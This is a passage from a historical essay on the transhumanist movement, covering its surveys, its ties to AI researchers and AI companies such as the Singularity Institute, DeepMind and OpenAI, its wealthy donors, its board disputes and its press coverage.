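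| IEET, 2013 | The WTA's statement, with 2050 instead of 2040 | 52% of those who supported singularitarianism agreed, and 31% of the others |

The dates explain some of the gap. Someone who expected a singularity in 2070 would have had to disagree with the WTA's statement but could have chosen Terasem's answer, because Terasem's period ended between 2062 and 2112.

The questions also differed in tone, since "cataclysmic" suggests a disaster and most transhumanists want "accelerating progress". The WTA's respondents had to accept or reject one strongly worded prediction, whereas Terasem's picked from six futures. Two of the six were extinction, which few people chose, and two were rapid expansion into space. The main alternative to the singularity was that "humans will slowly progress", which was unattractive to people who had just said they wanted to live for centuries.

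The IEET's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If Terasem's singularity believers had answered the IEET's statement as its supporters of singularitarianism did, and everybody else had answered as the IEET's other respondents did, about 43 percent would have agreed (52 percent of 56.5 percent, plus 31 percent of the remaining 43.5 percent). So a change of wording and date could remove roughly half of the gap. Supporting a movement is not the same as predicting an event, but the estimate suggests that transhumanists did not suddenly become much more confident between 2007 and 2012.

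Differences in recruitment may explain some of the remaining gap. The WTA surveyed its own members, while Pellissier relied heavily on two well-connected transhumanists, David Orban and Alex Lightman, who told thousands of Facebook friends and other followers about the survey. One website also made it a featured article, but the editor of another refused to link to it because she had doubts about its privacy and methods. Nobody knows what population Pellissier's 818 respondents represent, so the 56.5 percent figure is only weak evidence about transhumanists in general.

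Reynolds drew a harsher conclusion from the WTA's result, that many members seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm. The question doesn't support this, because people who think an upheaval is coming whatever they do can reasonably join an association that hopes to make it go better. Reynolds also noted that only 46 percent thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society. That answer is more worrying, because the association's FAQ called for stable democratic institutions to protect each group from the other, though some of the remaining 54 percent may have been unsure.

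In the IEET survey, 58 percent of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 percent of everyone else. Hughes suggests that the idea of a sudden break that leads to a new society has long appealed to revolutionaries.

### MacFarlane's fieldwork and the movement today

MacFarlane attended transhumanist events for 24 months, mainly in London and California, interviewed 23 people and received written answers from ten more. Nearly all were men and all were white. He found the participants through meetings and personal introductions, so they do not represent transhumanists in general, but he could observe things that a questionnaire would miss, such as how transhumanists spend their time.

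He distinguishes hobbyists, fantasists, specialists and consumers. London Futurists, a monthly discussion group, attracted professionals, often in science or computing, and some of them pitched business ideas in the pub afterwards. A regular at a similar group in New York told him that many attendees were "out to make money" and that events on philosophy drew smaller crowds. Relatively few of the people he interviewed or surveyed were developing enhancement technologies themselves.

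The atmosphere was different at RAAD Fest (Revolution Against Aging and Death), an annual gathering in San Diego. Most attendees were baby boomers or older. Speakers told them to avoid negative people, and companies offered unproven anti-ageing treatments. MacFarlane was troubled to see hope sold to people who were afraid of dying. When he raised this with Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who works on ageing and spoke at the event, de Grey said that buying such treatments was a matter of consumer choice.

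MacFarlane concludes that transhumanists share a "techno-centred imagination", a habit of mixing what technology can do now with what it might do one day. They praised reason, but some doubted that the movement lived up to it. The organiser of a futurist group in Oakland laughed when asked whether rationality was essential to transhumanism, and said, "I would like for that to be true".

The movement looks small politically. Zoltan Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party in the United States in 2014. When MacFarlane finished his thesis in 2018, an international network recognised ten such parties as full affiliates and considered ten more not yet active enough to qualify. In Britain's 2015 general election, a candidate backed by the new UK party won 56 votes in Liverpool Walton. The party had deliberately picked a safe seat and called the campaign a symbolic gesture. Its later petition asking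 the government to exempt supposedly brain-enhancing drugs from a ban collected 598 signatures. Humanity+ still exists, with Vita-More as its executive director, but recent membership figures are hard to find.

Counting members also leaves out people who share the ideas but avoid the name. When MacFarlane asked his interviewees whether they identified with transhumanism, nine said yes, three said no and seven were ambivalent. One enthusiast, Chris Monteiro, blamed "branding" and thought many more people would qualify as transhumanists than would ever use the word. In the IEET's survey, about two-thirds of technoprogressives strongly supported transhumanism, but only a third belonged to Humanity+.

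## What AI researchers brought to the movement and took from it

Membership surveys can't show how much AI researchers shaped transhumanism, because someone can influence a movement through one book without joining it. Four researchers come up most often: Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis. They gave transhumanists arguments, numbers and some scientific respectability. But none of them wrote the documents that set out the World Transhumanist Association's aims, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to build an AI programme within the movement, was self-taught.

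### Four researchers

Moravec contributed the most. In his late-1980s book *Mind Children*, he presented intelligent robots as humanity's descendants. He also described how a robot surgeon might upload a conscious patient by replacing the brain with a simulation, one thin layer at a time. Bostrom credits two 1999 books, one by Moravec and one by Ray Kurzweil, with bringing such ideas to a wider audience.

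Moravec's clearest effect on the movement is his estimate that a computer would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match a human brain. Bostrom used it in the WTA's FAQ. Moravec had calculated how much computing would reproduce the retina's signal processing and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The FAQ also gives a higher estimate of 10¹⁷, found by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 10 instructions per signal.

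IBM expected its Blue Gene/L computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second in 2005, which would be enough on Moravec's figure but 500 times too slow on the higher one. Closing that gap would take about nine doublings, so at one doubling every 18 months computers would not catch up until around 2018. Bostrom added that nobody could easily say how long the software would take.

Transhumanists did not accept all of Moravec's ideas. He was content for machines to replace people, while for Bostrom the "paramount question" was how to make superintelligence benefit people rather than harm them.

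Minsky mainly lent the movement his reputation. He helped propose the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many historians treat as the founding event of AI. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) recounts his later argument that some machines were "already potentially more conscious than are people". He also wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on molecular machines, which inspired many transhumanists. Minsky was the first name in Bostrom's list of people who had given reasons to consider human-level AI a serious prospect within half a century. This support helped outsiders take the subject seriously, but it doesn't show that he changed what any transhumanist organisation did. There is little evidence about his talks at the movement's conferences.

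Goertzel was more involved in the movement's organisations. He founded the AI start-up Webmind in the 1990s and later, well after the movement had formed, directed research at the Singularity Institute and chaired Humanity+. He was both a transhumanist and an AI researcher, so it is hard to say whether his transhumanism influenced his research or the reverse. De Garis, who tried to build artificial brains out of evolved neural networks, predicted that a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them would kill billions. Few other transhumanists were as gloomy then, and it is hard to trace any of their organisations' decisions to him.

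### AI in the 1998 Declaration and in the plan for an institute

The WTA began with no special interest in AI. In *Announcement*, a message to the Extropians list that February, Bostrom (1998) gave the WTA's aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" and did not mention AI. The draft he posted the next month, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), mentions AI only in a phrase about overcoming "limitations on human and artificial intellects". In *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, he then suggested adding the clause on well-being that covers artificial minds. In April he announced the text under its present name, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998).

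*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) treated artificial minds as one more kind of mind that might be improved and that deserved good treatment. It did not single AI out as a danger. Humanity+ credits 22 people with the declaration, but Moravec, Minsky, Goertzel, de Garis and Yudkowsky are not among them. The 2009 version called reducing existential risks an urgent priority, but still mentioned artificial intellects only in the clause on well-being.

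Bostrom himself gave AI more attention in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), which put superintelligent machines first in a list of ten possibilities, ahead of mood control, space colonies and cryonics. He wrote that the new way of thinking was taking shape among "leading computer scientists" and other researchers, but he didn't name any AI researcher. His main example of a technology that might cause extinction was nanotechnology.

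Nanotechnology was also the reason for the first programme that put AI at the centre. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Nanotechnology is the technology most likely to wipe out humanity.
2. A mind more intelligent than any human could prevent this, and AI is the quickest way to create one.
3. People must therefore build such an AI before anybody can fight a war with nanotechnology.
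4. Nobody can count on having more than about ten years.

Yudkowsky wanted to start with a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly. Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software. Companies would use early versions to find errors in computer code, and the profits would support an industry working on improvements. A non-profit institute would pay for the prototype and the final project. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted the plan to the Extropians and two other lists on 1 January 2000. He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July, and soon dropped the planned industry and the open-source project in favour of a small private team.

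| | WTA's founding texts, 1998 | Yudkowsky's plan, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | One kind of mind among several | The means to everything else |
| Deadline | None | 2010, and preferably 2005 |
| Main danger | Disaster or war involving advanced technologies | Nanotechnology arriving before AI |
| Immediate task | Research, debate and academic respectability | Writing a self-improving program |
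| Government | "A social order where responsible decisions can be implemented" | Oppose regulation of AI, or evade it |

The last row shows how far apart the two programmes were. Yudkowsky thought some laws might be inconvenient enough that the project would move to Australia or even China. The two groups still worked together, and the Singularity Institute sponsored the WTA's annual conference in 2004 and in 2005, when it was held in Caracas. That gave an AI organisation a visible place in the movement, though sponsorship alone doesn't show that the WTA changed its priorities.

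This is an example of AI researchers shaping the movement only if Yudkowsky counts as an AI researcher. Bostrom called him an independent scholar in 2005, while the Singularity Institute called him an "artificial intelligence researcher" in a 2011 strategic plan. He came to the subject through transhumanist circles, not a university department or a company laboratory, so the AI programme is better evidence of a change from within the movement than of influence from the AI profession.

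### Yudkowsky's two changes of course

The institute, now called MIRI, says on its history page that its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that they realised between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not share human values.

At first Yudkowsky added safety to the plan without slowing it down. In 2001 he announced, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". He also mentioned efforts to promote Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent goals, to other projects. He later criticized this period harshly in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on the website Read the Sequences, writing that his younger self kept admitting a little more doubt but always found new justifications for the same plan.

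He dates the break to late 2002. In another essay on that site, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realising what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, the machine would be too clever to go wrong. He now saw that even the most careful project in the world would not be safe if it took less care than the task required, and that a good argument for accepting a risk did not reduce the risk.

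This also answered the argument that careful people should build AGI first. If a careful team and a careless one would both lose control of what they built, people gain nothing when the careful team wins. Yudkowsky thought developers found it easier to imagine reading about a rival's success in the newspapers than making a mistake that killed everyone. He also said that an AGI researcher who admitted "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once, because other researchers respected only people who had a program or were asking for money to write one.

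Yudkowsky had decided to stop and work out the theory, but he still wanted to build the machine, later and more safely. Until 2006, the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2013 and 2018 it worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment. Its leaders became pessimistic around 2020. Nearly twenty years after deciding to delay, Yudkowsky came to want nobody to build the machine, and MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

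The evidence for the first change is mostly Yudkowsky's own memory, in essays he wrote years later to teach a lesson about rational thinking. Documents from 1999 to 2001 confirm his starting position. His account also fits the institute's decision in 2003 to cancel Flare, a programming language it had been developing for AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review based on his old papers and mailing-list posts, gives a less flattering interpretation, that "some dramatic and confident belief" about technology guided him at every stage and that the older beliefs proved wrong. Both accounts could be true, since someone can correct a serious error and remain overconfident.

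### From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI

The movement also influenced people who founded AI companies. The evidence for this is of three kinds, from weakest to strongest: contact, where people met or worked together; a stated motive, where a founder credits an idea; and a shown effect, where something would clearly have gone differently without the movement.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had plenty of contact with the movement. He worked at Goertzel's Webmind before his doctorate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to his TEDAI speaker biography, *Shane Legg*. The prize rewarded work he had already finished, so it can't explain why he did it. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about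 AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His account is more useful because it gives a motive, or at least a source for the belief that made AGI seem worth working on, although he gave it long after DeepMind had succeeded.

Demis Hassabis met Legg through academic research at University College London in 2009. The following year, both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel there and won his backing. If so, the movement helped DeepMind raise money. But Hassabis already had a project to pitch when he went, so the meeting can't have given him the idea.

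Retellings of this story tend to overstate the links. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and later supported work on AI risk, objected in the online discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round of investment and ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind.

The most direct testimony about OpenAI comes from Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman took part in that decision, so his account is much better evidence than an outsider's theory. But he gave no details, and he was writing more than seven years later. It also suited him to argue that a leading opponent of AGI had sped it up. OpenAI's early emails might show whether Yudkowsky's ideas influenced the decision or were only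 discussed.

The institute also reached people outside the AI business. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported that several readers had asked about donating to the institute. The post's writer had read LessWrong and spoken to the institute's president, Michael Vassar, but knew little else about the subject. The writer was interested in the community partly because many of its members thought carefully about how to do as much good as possible. Contact of this kind later mattered to effective altruism.

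### From the WTA to an Oxford institute

Bostrom's career is the easiest path to trace because he wrote both the transhumanist texts and the academic ones. In 2002 he published his paper on existential risk in the WTA's journal, which had recently changed its name from the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In 2005 he became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*.

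Some of the book's main ideas had already appeared in the WTA's FAQ. Bostrom distinguished there between "weak" superintelligence, a human-like mind that runs much faster, and the "strong" kind, which is also better in quality. He explained that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into a human intellect. In the book he called the two kinds "speed" and "quality" superintelligence and added a third, "collective" superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together. His definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field hardly changed between the 1998 essay and the book.

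The overlap shows that Bostrom's transhumanist work influenced the book, but not why Oxford gave him an institute. Historians would need the university's and the donor's records to explain that. He had also grown more cautious by then. In a September 2001 postscript to *What is Transhumanism?*, he said that he now paid more attention to obstacles and downsides, and that many people's fear of transhumanism reflected a legitimate concern about losing things they valued.

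The book reached both academics and founders. Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) traced the way scholars discuss superintelligence to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. These scholars mostly assume that the first superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile, depending on the goals its programmers give it. Pueyo objected that this turns a political problem into a technical one. A superintelligence might serve a company's aims perfectly and still do great harm, because competition rewards companies that grow whether or not people benefit. The objection is evidence of the movement's influence, since Pueyo was trying to change a framework that two transhumanists had done much to establish.

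### The profession's answer in 2009

Most AI researchers had no part in the movement. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and its chairs published an interim report that August.

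The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some members suggested explaining to the public why researchers thought such radical outcomes unlikely. But the panel also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex AI systems would be valuable, so that fewer of them behaved unexpectedly.

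The report is good evidence that transhumanist ideas had not won over the profession's leaders by 2009. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers as a whole, because Horvitz chose the panel's members and they did not poll their colleagues. The panel also shows that the ideas had become too prominent for the AAAI to ignore. The members' scepticism is weak evidence that they were right, and their reassurance looks much less convincing now that AI has advanced so far.

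The movement had little to do with the methods behind that advance. In his plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a true AI would need a huge amount of original design and was "not a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Today's language models come from fairly simple training methods applied with enormous amounts of computing power and text. But he correctly called source code the natural domain of AI and expected programmers to be among its first important users.

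### Interest without a transhumanist source

In 1998 no machine came close to general human intelligence, so anyone who took the prospect seriously had to rely on arguments like Moravec's. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An official, an investor or a student can now conclude from these results that advanced AI matters, without having heard of the Extropians.

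MIRI's own history supports this. In it, MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT with starting "a much wider discussion about extinction risk from AI than had existed before". This is convincing because MIRI had been warning people for two decades and had good reason to claim the credit for itself.

The movement no longer has a monopoly on the subject, but its vocabulary is still in use. In June 2026, at an event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He had by then run an AI laboratory for more than fifteen years and could judge AI's growing power without relying on transhumanists. His use of "singularity" shows only that the term had become familiar enough to use in front of a business school audience.

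Private records would help to settle who influenced whom. The WTA's working list from early 1998 would show who first proposed the phrases about artificial intellects, and letters between Max More and Moravec might show whether the Extropians changed their programme after hearing him speak. For DeepMind, the most useful evidence would be drafts of its business plan from before and after the Singularity Summit of August 2010. If the aim of building AGI was already in the earlier drafts and did not change, the Summit gave the founders little more than an investor.

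## How technology executives and donors changed its money and publicity

Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and DeepMind backer, had funded causes close to transhumanism since at least 2006. He and a few other rich donors had far more money than the movement's own associations, and most of their known gifts went to institutes specialising in ageing, AI or floating cities. These gifts helped determine which groups within the movement could afford staff and research, but there is much less evidence that the donors set those groups' goals.

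### What Thiel paid for

In September 2006 Thiel promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which supported Aubrey de Grey's research on ageing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) gave only the total, but most of the money depended on other donors. According to Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*, Thiel would give $500,000 over three years for early research, and add 50 cents to every dollar that others gave for de Grey's research before the end of 2009, up to $3 million. He would owe the full amount only if others gave $6 million.

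The foundation had launched in 2003 and had already raised more than $3.5 million in pledges when Thiel donated, so he was enlarging a programme that other people had designed. Fortune (2016) later reported, incorrectly, that he had given de Grey the money to start it. Fight Aging!'s *From Around the Web on Thiel's $3.5 Million Donation* reprinted a journalist's paraphrase of why Thiel chose the foundation. He thought investors and scientists neglected the root causes of ageing because treatments for its effects, such as Alzheimer's disease, promised quicker profits.

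Thiel did not found the Singularity Institute either, but he was one of its most important early donors. These are the main documented gifts to it and to related groups:

| Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Methuselah Foundation | $500,000, plus up to $3 million in matching funds, promised in 2006 |
| Thiel Foundation | Singularity Institute, now MIRI | $1,627,000 in total |
| Thiel | Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating cities | $250,000, plus up to $100,000 in matching funds, for 2010 |
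| Jason Hope, an Arizona businessman | SENS Foundation, which supports de Grey's approach to ageing | $500,000 in 2010 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | MIRI | $5,411,216 in total |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism | MIRI | $15,925,143 in total |

The MIRI totals come from MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, and the seasteading figures come from The Seasteading Institute. MIRI doesn't break down the Thiel Foundation's total by year. The totals for Buterin and Open Philanthropy include any matching funds their gifts attracted, so they may overstate what each donor gave.

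Hughes, writing for the IEET (2016), complained that Thiel's philanthropy had "dominated futurist organizations". His own think tank ran on "a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year", so Thiel's 2010 grant for floating cities could have funded it for roughly a decade. The complaint fits MIRI's early years better than its later ones. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a single grant of $3.75 million, more than twice the Thiel Foundation's total. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists several anonymous cryptocurrency investors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2017.

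In December 2010, Thiel invited wealthy acquaintances to Breakthrough Philanthropy, a San Francisco fundraiser where eight organisations each had a few minutes to make their case. Ben Goertzel spoke for Humanity+, the former WTA, and Michael Vassar for the Singularity Institute, according to the Santa Fe Institute, which was also one of the eight. Thiel's foundation promised to match each guest's gifts to each organisation, up to $1,000. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* put the audience at about 200, which would have capped Thiel's contribution to Humanity+ at about $200,000. The association's accounts for 2010 and 2011 would show how much it received.

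Hope announced his $500,000 gift soon after the event. The Fight Aging! post *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* says that long networking behind the scenes probably did more to secure it than the speeches. Another writer quoted in the post was surprised by how many guests already had ties to at least one of the groups. Thiel's influence may have come as much from introducing donors to one another as from his own donations.

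### Companies and a singularity school

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, launched Singularity University in 2009 on the campus of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Google and other companies sponsored it. Entrepreneurs paid tens of thousands of dollars to attend, and they heard about accelerating technology and met investors there.

Google's sponsorship of Singularity University publicly associated a large company with the word "singularity", which no transhumanist association had managed. Google could have valued the school as a place to meet promising founders, so the sponsorship doesn't show that its managers expected a singularity. The school could charge students and attract sponsors, so it had little need for transhumanist members. It spread one of the movement's most striking ideas but didn't make the movement much larger.

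### Payments from Jeffrey Epstein

The financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who went to jail in Florida in 2008, also gave money to transhumanist organizations. Humanity+ has confirmed receiving $100,000 in 2018 from Gratitude America, one of Epstein's charities. It says the money was for AI research, the ethical use of AI and public awareness of AI's benefits. It also says that Epstein's name was not on the donation and that it knew nothing of his alleged crimes. Humanity+ doesn't discuss any earlier payments in its statement.

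Goertzel, in *Goertzel vs Epstein*, says Epstein gave his projects about $360,000 between 2001 and 2016. The first and largest payment was $100,000 for a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico. In 2009 Epstein gave the Singularity Institute $2,000 for a videographer. Two payments for Goertzel's work, $10,000 in 2011 and $30,000 in 2013, went through Humanity+. Most of the rest supported a book, conferences and AI research in Hong Kong and Ethiopia.

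Goertzel reconstructed the list mostly from emails that the US government released, and he warns that some details may be slightly wrong. He mistakenly says that about $100,000 came after Epstein's 2008 sentence and the rest before it. In his own list, only the 2001 fellowship came before the sentence, and about $260,000 came after it. The 2018 donation to Humanity+ is not on the list.

Other figures also differ from Goertzel's. The *New York Times*, as quoted by LittleSis, reported a gift of $20,000 to the WTA in 2011, twice the amount Goertzel reports for that year. *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants*, a Yeni Şafak article citing the *South China Morning Post*, says that at least $113,000 passed through Humanity+ to Goertzel's company Novamente between 2010 and 2015. Goertzel names Humanity+ as the channel for only $40,000, but he doesn't say how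 another $100,000 in matching funds for Hong Kong grants reached the projects.

The payments mattered more than their size suggests because Hong Kong's government required private sponsors to cover a tenth of a project's costs. Novamente's sponsorship helped three university projects obtain about $1.14 million in public money, which paid for AI research, not for a transhumanist campaign. Goertzel says that Epstein never tried to control the work, and that one of Epstein's suggestions, IQ tests for AI systems, led to a design that nobody funded. Goertzel has an obvious reason to play down Epstein's role, but these accounts contain no evidence that Epstein set Humanity+'s policy.

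### Who took over the board

Hughes, a leader of the side that lost the 2009 board election, makes the strongest claim that rich donors changed the movement's direction. He says that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the board and pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who ran the Seasteading Institute and is a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. According to Hughes, they then came to dominate organised transhumanism with the help of Thiel's philanthropy, although most transhumanists leaned left.

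The quarrel was already several years old. When members of the Extropians' later mailing list called the WTA socialist in 2006, Hughes replied that Max More and Natasha Vita-More were its honorary vice-chairs. By December 2008, five board members' terms were about to end and two others were leaving, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008). Only dues-paying members could run or vote.

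The election result only partly fits Hughes's account. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists eight winners. Friedman won a one-year seat, but four other winners, George Dvorsky, Mike Treder, Mike LaTorra and Ben Goertzel, had ties to Hughes's own IEET. Goertzel was also a Singularitarian, so he could count for either side, but Dvorsky and LaTorra had worked closely with Hughes. In August 2009 Hughes was still sending Humanity+'s press releases, including one that Clement forwarded with his congratulations in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (2009).

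The larger change came a year later, in January 2010, when the IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were stepping down and that Goertzel would chair the board. The IEET didn't say that anybody had forced them out, though organisations often describe unwilling departures politely. Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, was standing in the next election, as was Vassar of the Singularity Institute, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010). If Hughes's opponents did take over, they seem to have needed two elections and some resignations, and some of them were older Extropians regaining influence, not newcomers with Silicon Valley money.

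There doesn't seem to be a comparable account by the winners. The closest is Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), by a blogger who supported longer lives and was not a candidate. The blogger complained that Humanity+ had become an "unthreatening organization" preoccupied with policy and government, and preferred "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly". A reader who commented on the IEET's announcement similarly hoped that the new board would return to "radical and visionary futurism". Both thought Humanity+ had become too tame. That differs from thinking it too left-wing, but the blogger's distrust of government suggests that the two complaints often went together.

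Amor Mundi (2009), a blog critical of the whole movement, disputed Hughes's account of its politics. A month after the vote, it argued that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported a guaranteed basic income, which Hughes had presented as a transhumanist policy. The WTA's surveys support Hughes on political labels, since the left outnumbered libertarians in 2005, but people can call themselves progressive without wanting a basic income.

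The surveys also may not describe the voters. If they included non-paying members, the membership could have leaned left while the voters were libertarian. As voting opened, Fight Aging! reprinted an announcement that still invited people to become voting members, so either side could have recruited supporters at the last moment. All the Mormon Transhumanist Association's voting members could vote too. The vote totals and the dates voters joined would show whether anybody organised a takeover. Thiel supported Friedman's institute, but no public evidence shows that he paid for a campaign or asked anyone to run.

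### From a "Californian cult" to a date on a magazine cover

Journalists noticed the Extropians before the large donors did. Ed Regis's 1994 feature in *Wired* treated them as a curiosity but let them explain themselves. In a passage quoted in Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism*, More said he had dropped the surname O'Connor because his new name would remind him of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) introduced British readers to a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and to Jay Prime Positive, a charming young man who was considering what kind of body he wanted after uploading his mind.

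*Wired* both reported on the extropians and consulted them. Jaron Lanier avoided naming the magazine when he discussed extropian ideas in an editorial for *SPIN*, but he said elsewhere that readers could find such ideas in "just about any issue" of *Wired*. In June 1999 one of its editors asked the Extropians list for help with an issue on futurism, as a member's reply, *Re: Question from Wired magazine*, shows. The editor wanted to know why life extension and personal flying machines had not arrived yet. Later that year the magazine described the group as having "boundless faith" in science, and a member quoted the passage approvingly in *Re: Wired Article*.

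Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought related ideas to a much larger audience by attacking them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his worries to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines might copy themselves out of control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

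Joy's position in the industry made his essay news. Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with the optimists around him. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay "scary stuff" and said sensationalists had seized on Joy's quotation from the Unabomber, who had sent bombs to scientists. Joy neither funded nor joined the transhumanist movement, but he is probably the clearest example of an executive who changed its agenda. Transhumanists began to debate whether anybody could ban such research, and Vita-More's political committee counted him among its opponents.

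Kurzweil's best-sellers and the Singularity Summits later shifted attention from the Extropians' way of life to the date of the singularity. In February 2011 *TIME* put "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover. Dvorsky, who had organised transhumanist conferences, recalled in a 2022 Gizmodo retrospective that the cover convinced him the movement's ideas had gone from obscurity to "tickling the zeitgeist".

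The movement had its own magazine by then. In *I'm running for the Humanity+ Board* (2009), Dvorsky claimed that the first issue of *Humanity+ Magazine* had 500,000 readers, which would be about a hundred for every member of the association. As a candidate, Dvorsky had good reason to use the most flattering figure, and it may include people who opened only one article online.

Kurzweil became so prominent that outsiders began to misread the movement's history. Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy* (2010), written by a guest at Thiel's fundraiser that year, described Humanity+, Singularity University and the Singularity Institute as the three "Kurzweil-inspired groups". That was true of Singularity University, which he co-founded, but Bostrom and Pearce had started Humanity+, then called the WTA, before either of Kurzweil's best-known books on the subject appeared. The guest found Humanity+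 and Singularity University convincing but said the Singularity Institute's pitch "didn't work at all for me".

By this time reporters were increasingly writing about the donors too. One website advertised its report on the fundraiser as coverage of the "Billionaires' Singularity Dinner". A Forbes profile of Thiel mentioned that a political blogger had called him a "wackaloon", but took his support for life extension, floating platforms and friendly AI seriously because he was putting "serious money" into them. Thiel could attract reporters by funding ideas similar to those of the Extropians, who had drawn attention with their unusual names and opinions.

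### The executives' own words in 2025 and 2026

By 2022 Dvorsky thought public discussion of transhumanism had become barely noticeable. Anders Sandberg told him that much of the technology had become normal, but the aim of deliberately changing the human condition had not become mainstream. The word "singularity" remained more prominent. Sam Altman began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "we are past the event horizon", a reference to the boundary beyond which nothing can escape a black hole. Elon Musk had used the same image in February 2025, and wrote in January 2026 that humanity had entered the singularity.

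Altman also expected some people to connect themselves directly to machines, an old transhumanist hope. But he and Musk didn't present themselves as spokesmen for a movement, and they could point to powerful products. The word "singularity", which Vinge had to explain, was by then familiar enough for Altman to use in a title.

Thiel discussed transhumanism by name in the 2025 *New York Times* interview in which he said he did not want to become a computer program. He described its ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. He also said that, from an orthodox Christian point of view, such changes didn't go far enough, because people should transform their hearts and souls as well. He sympathized with the movement but criticized it on religious grounds, while most of its members have a secular outlook.

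These articles and statements are famous, so they may not be typical. A content analysis could take a random sample of press articles from each period and count how often the writers mentioned an association, an executive or a product, and how often they did so approvingly. It could also show whether coverage of the associations declined as executives became more prominent, or whether people just remember the executives better.

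### Whether the executives adopted the ideas or borrowed the words

People often call technology executives transhumanists even when the executives haven't used the word themselves. Hughes calls Thiel a "transhumanist billionaire", but a speaker biography for SMU, a university in Texas, describes his giving as support for freedom, AI research and "better health". Fortune reported that Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, had called mortality "incomprehensible" and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin hoped to "cure death". Both remarks fit transhumanism, but many people who have never heard of the movement also want to avoid death.

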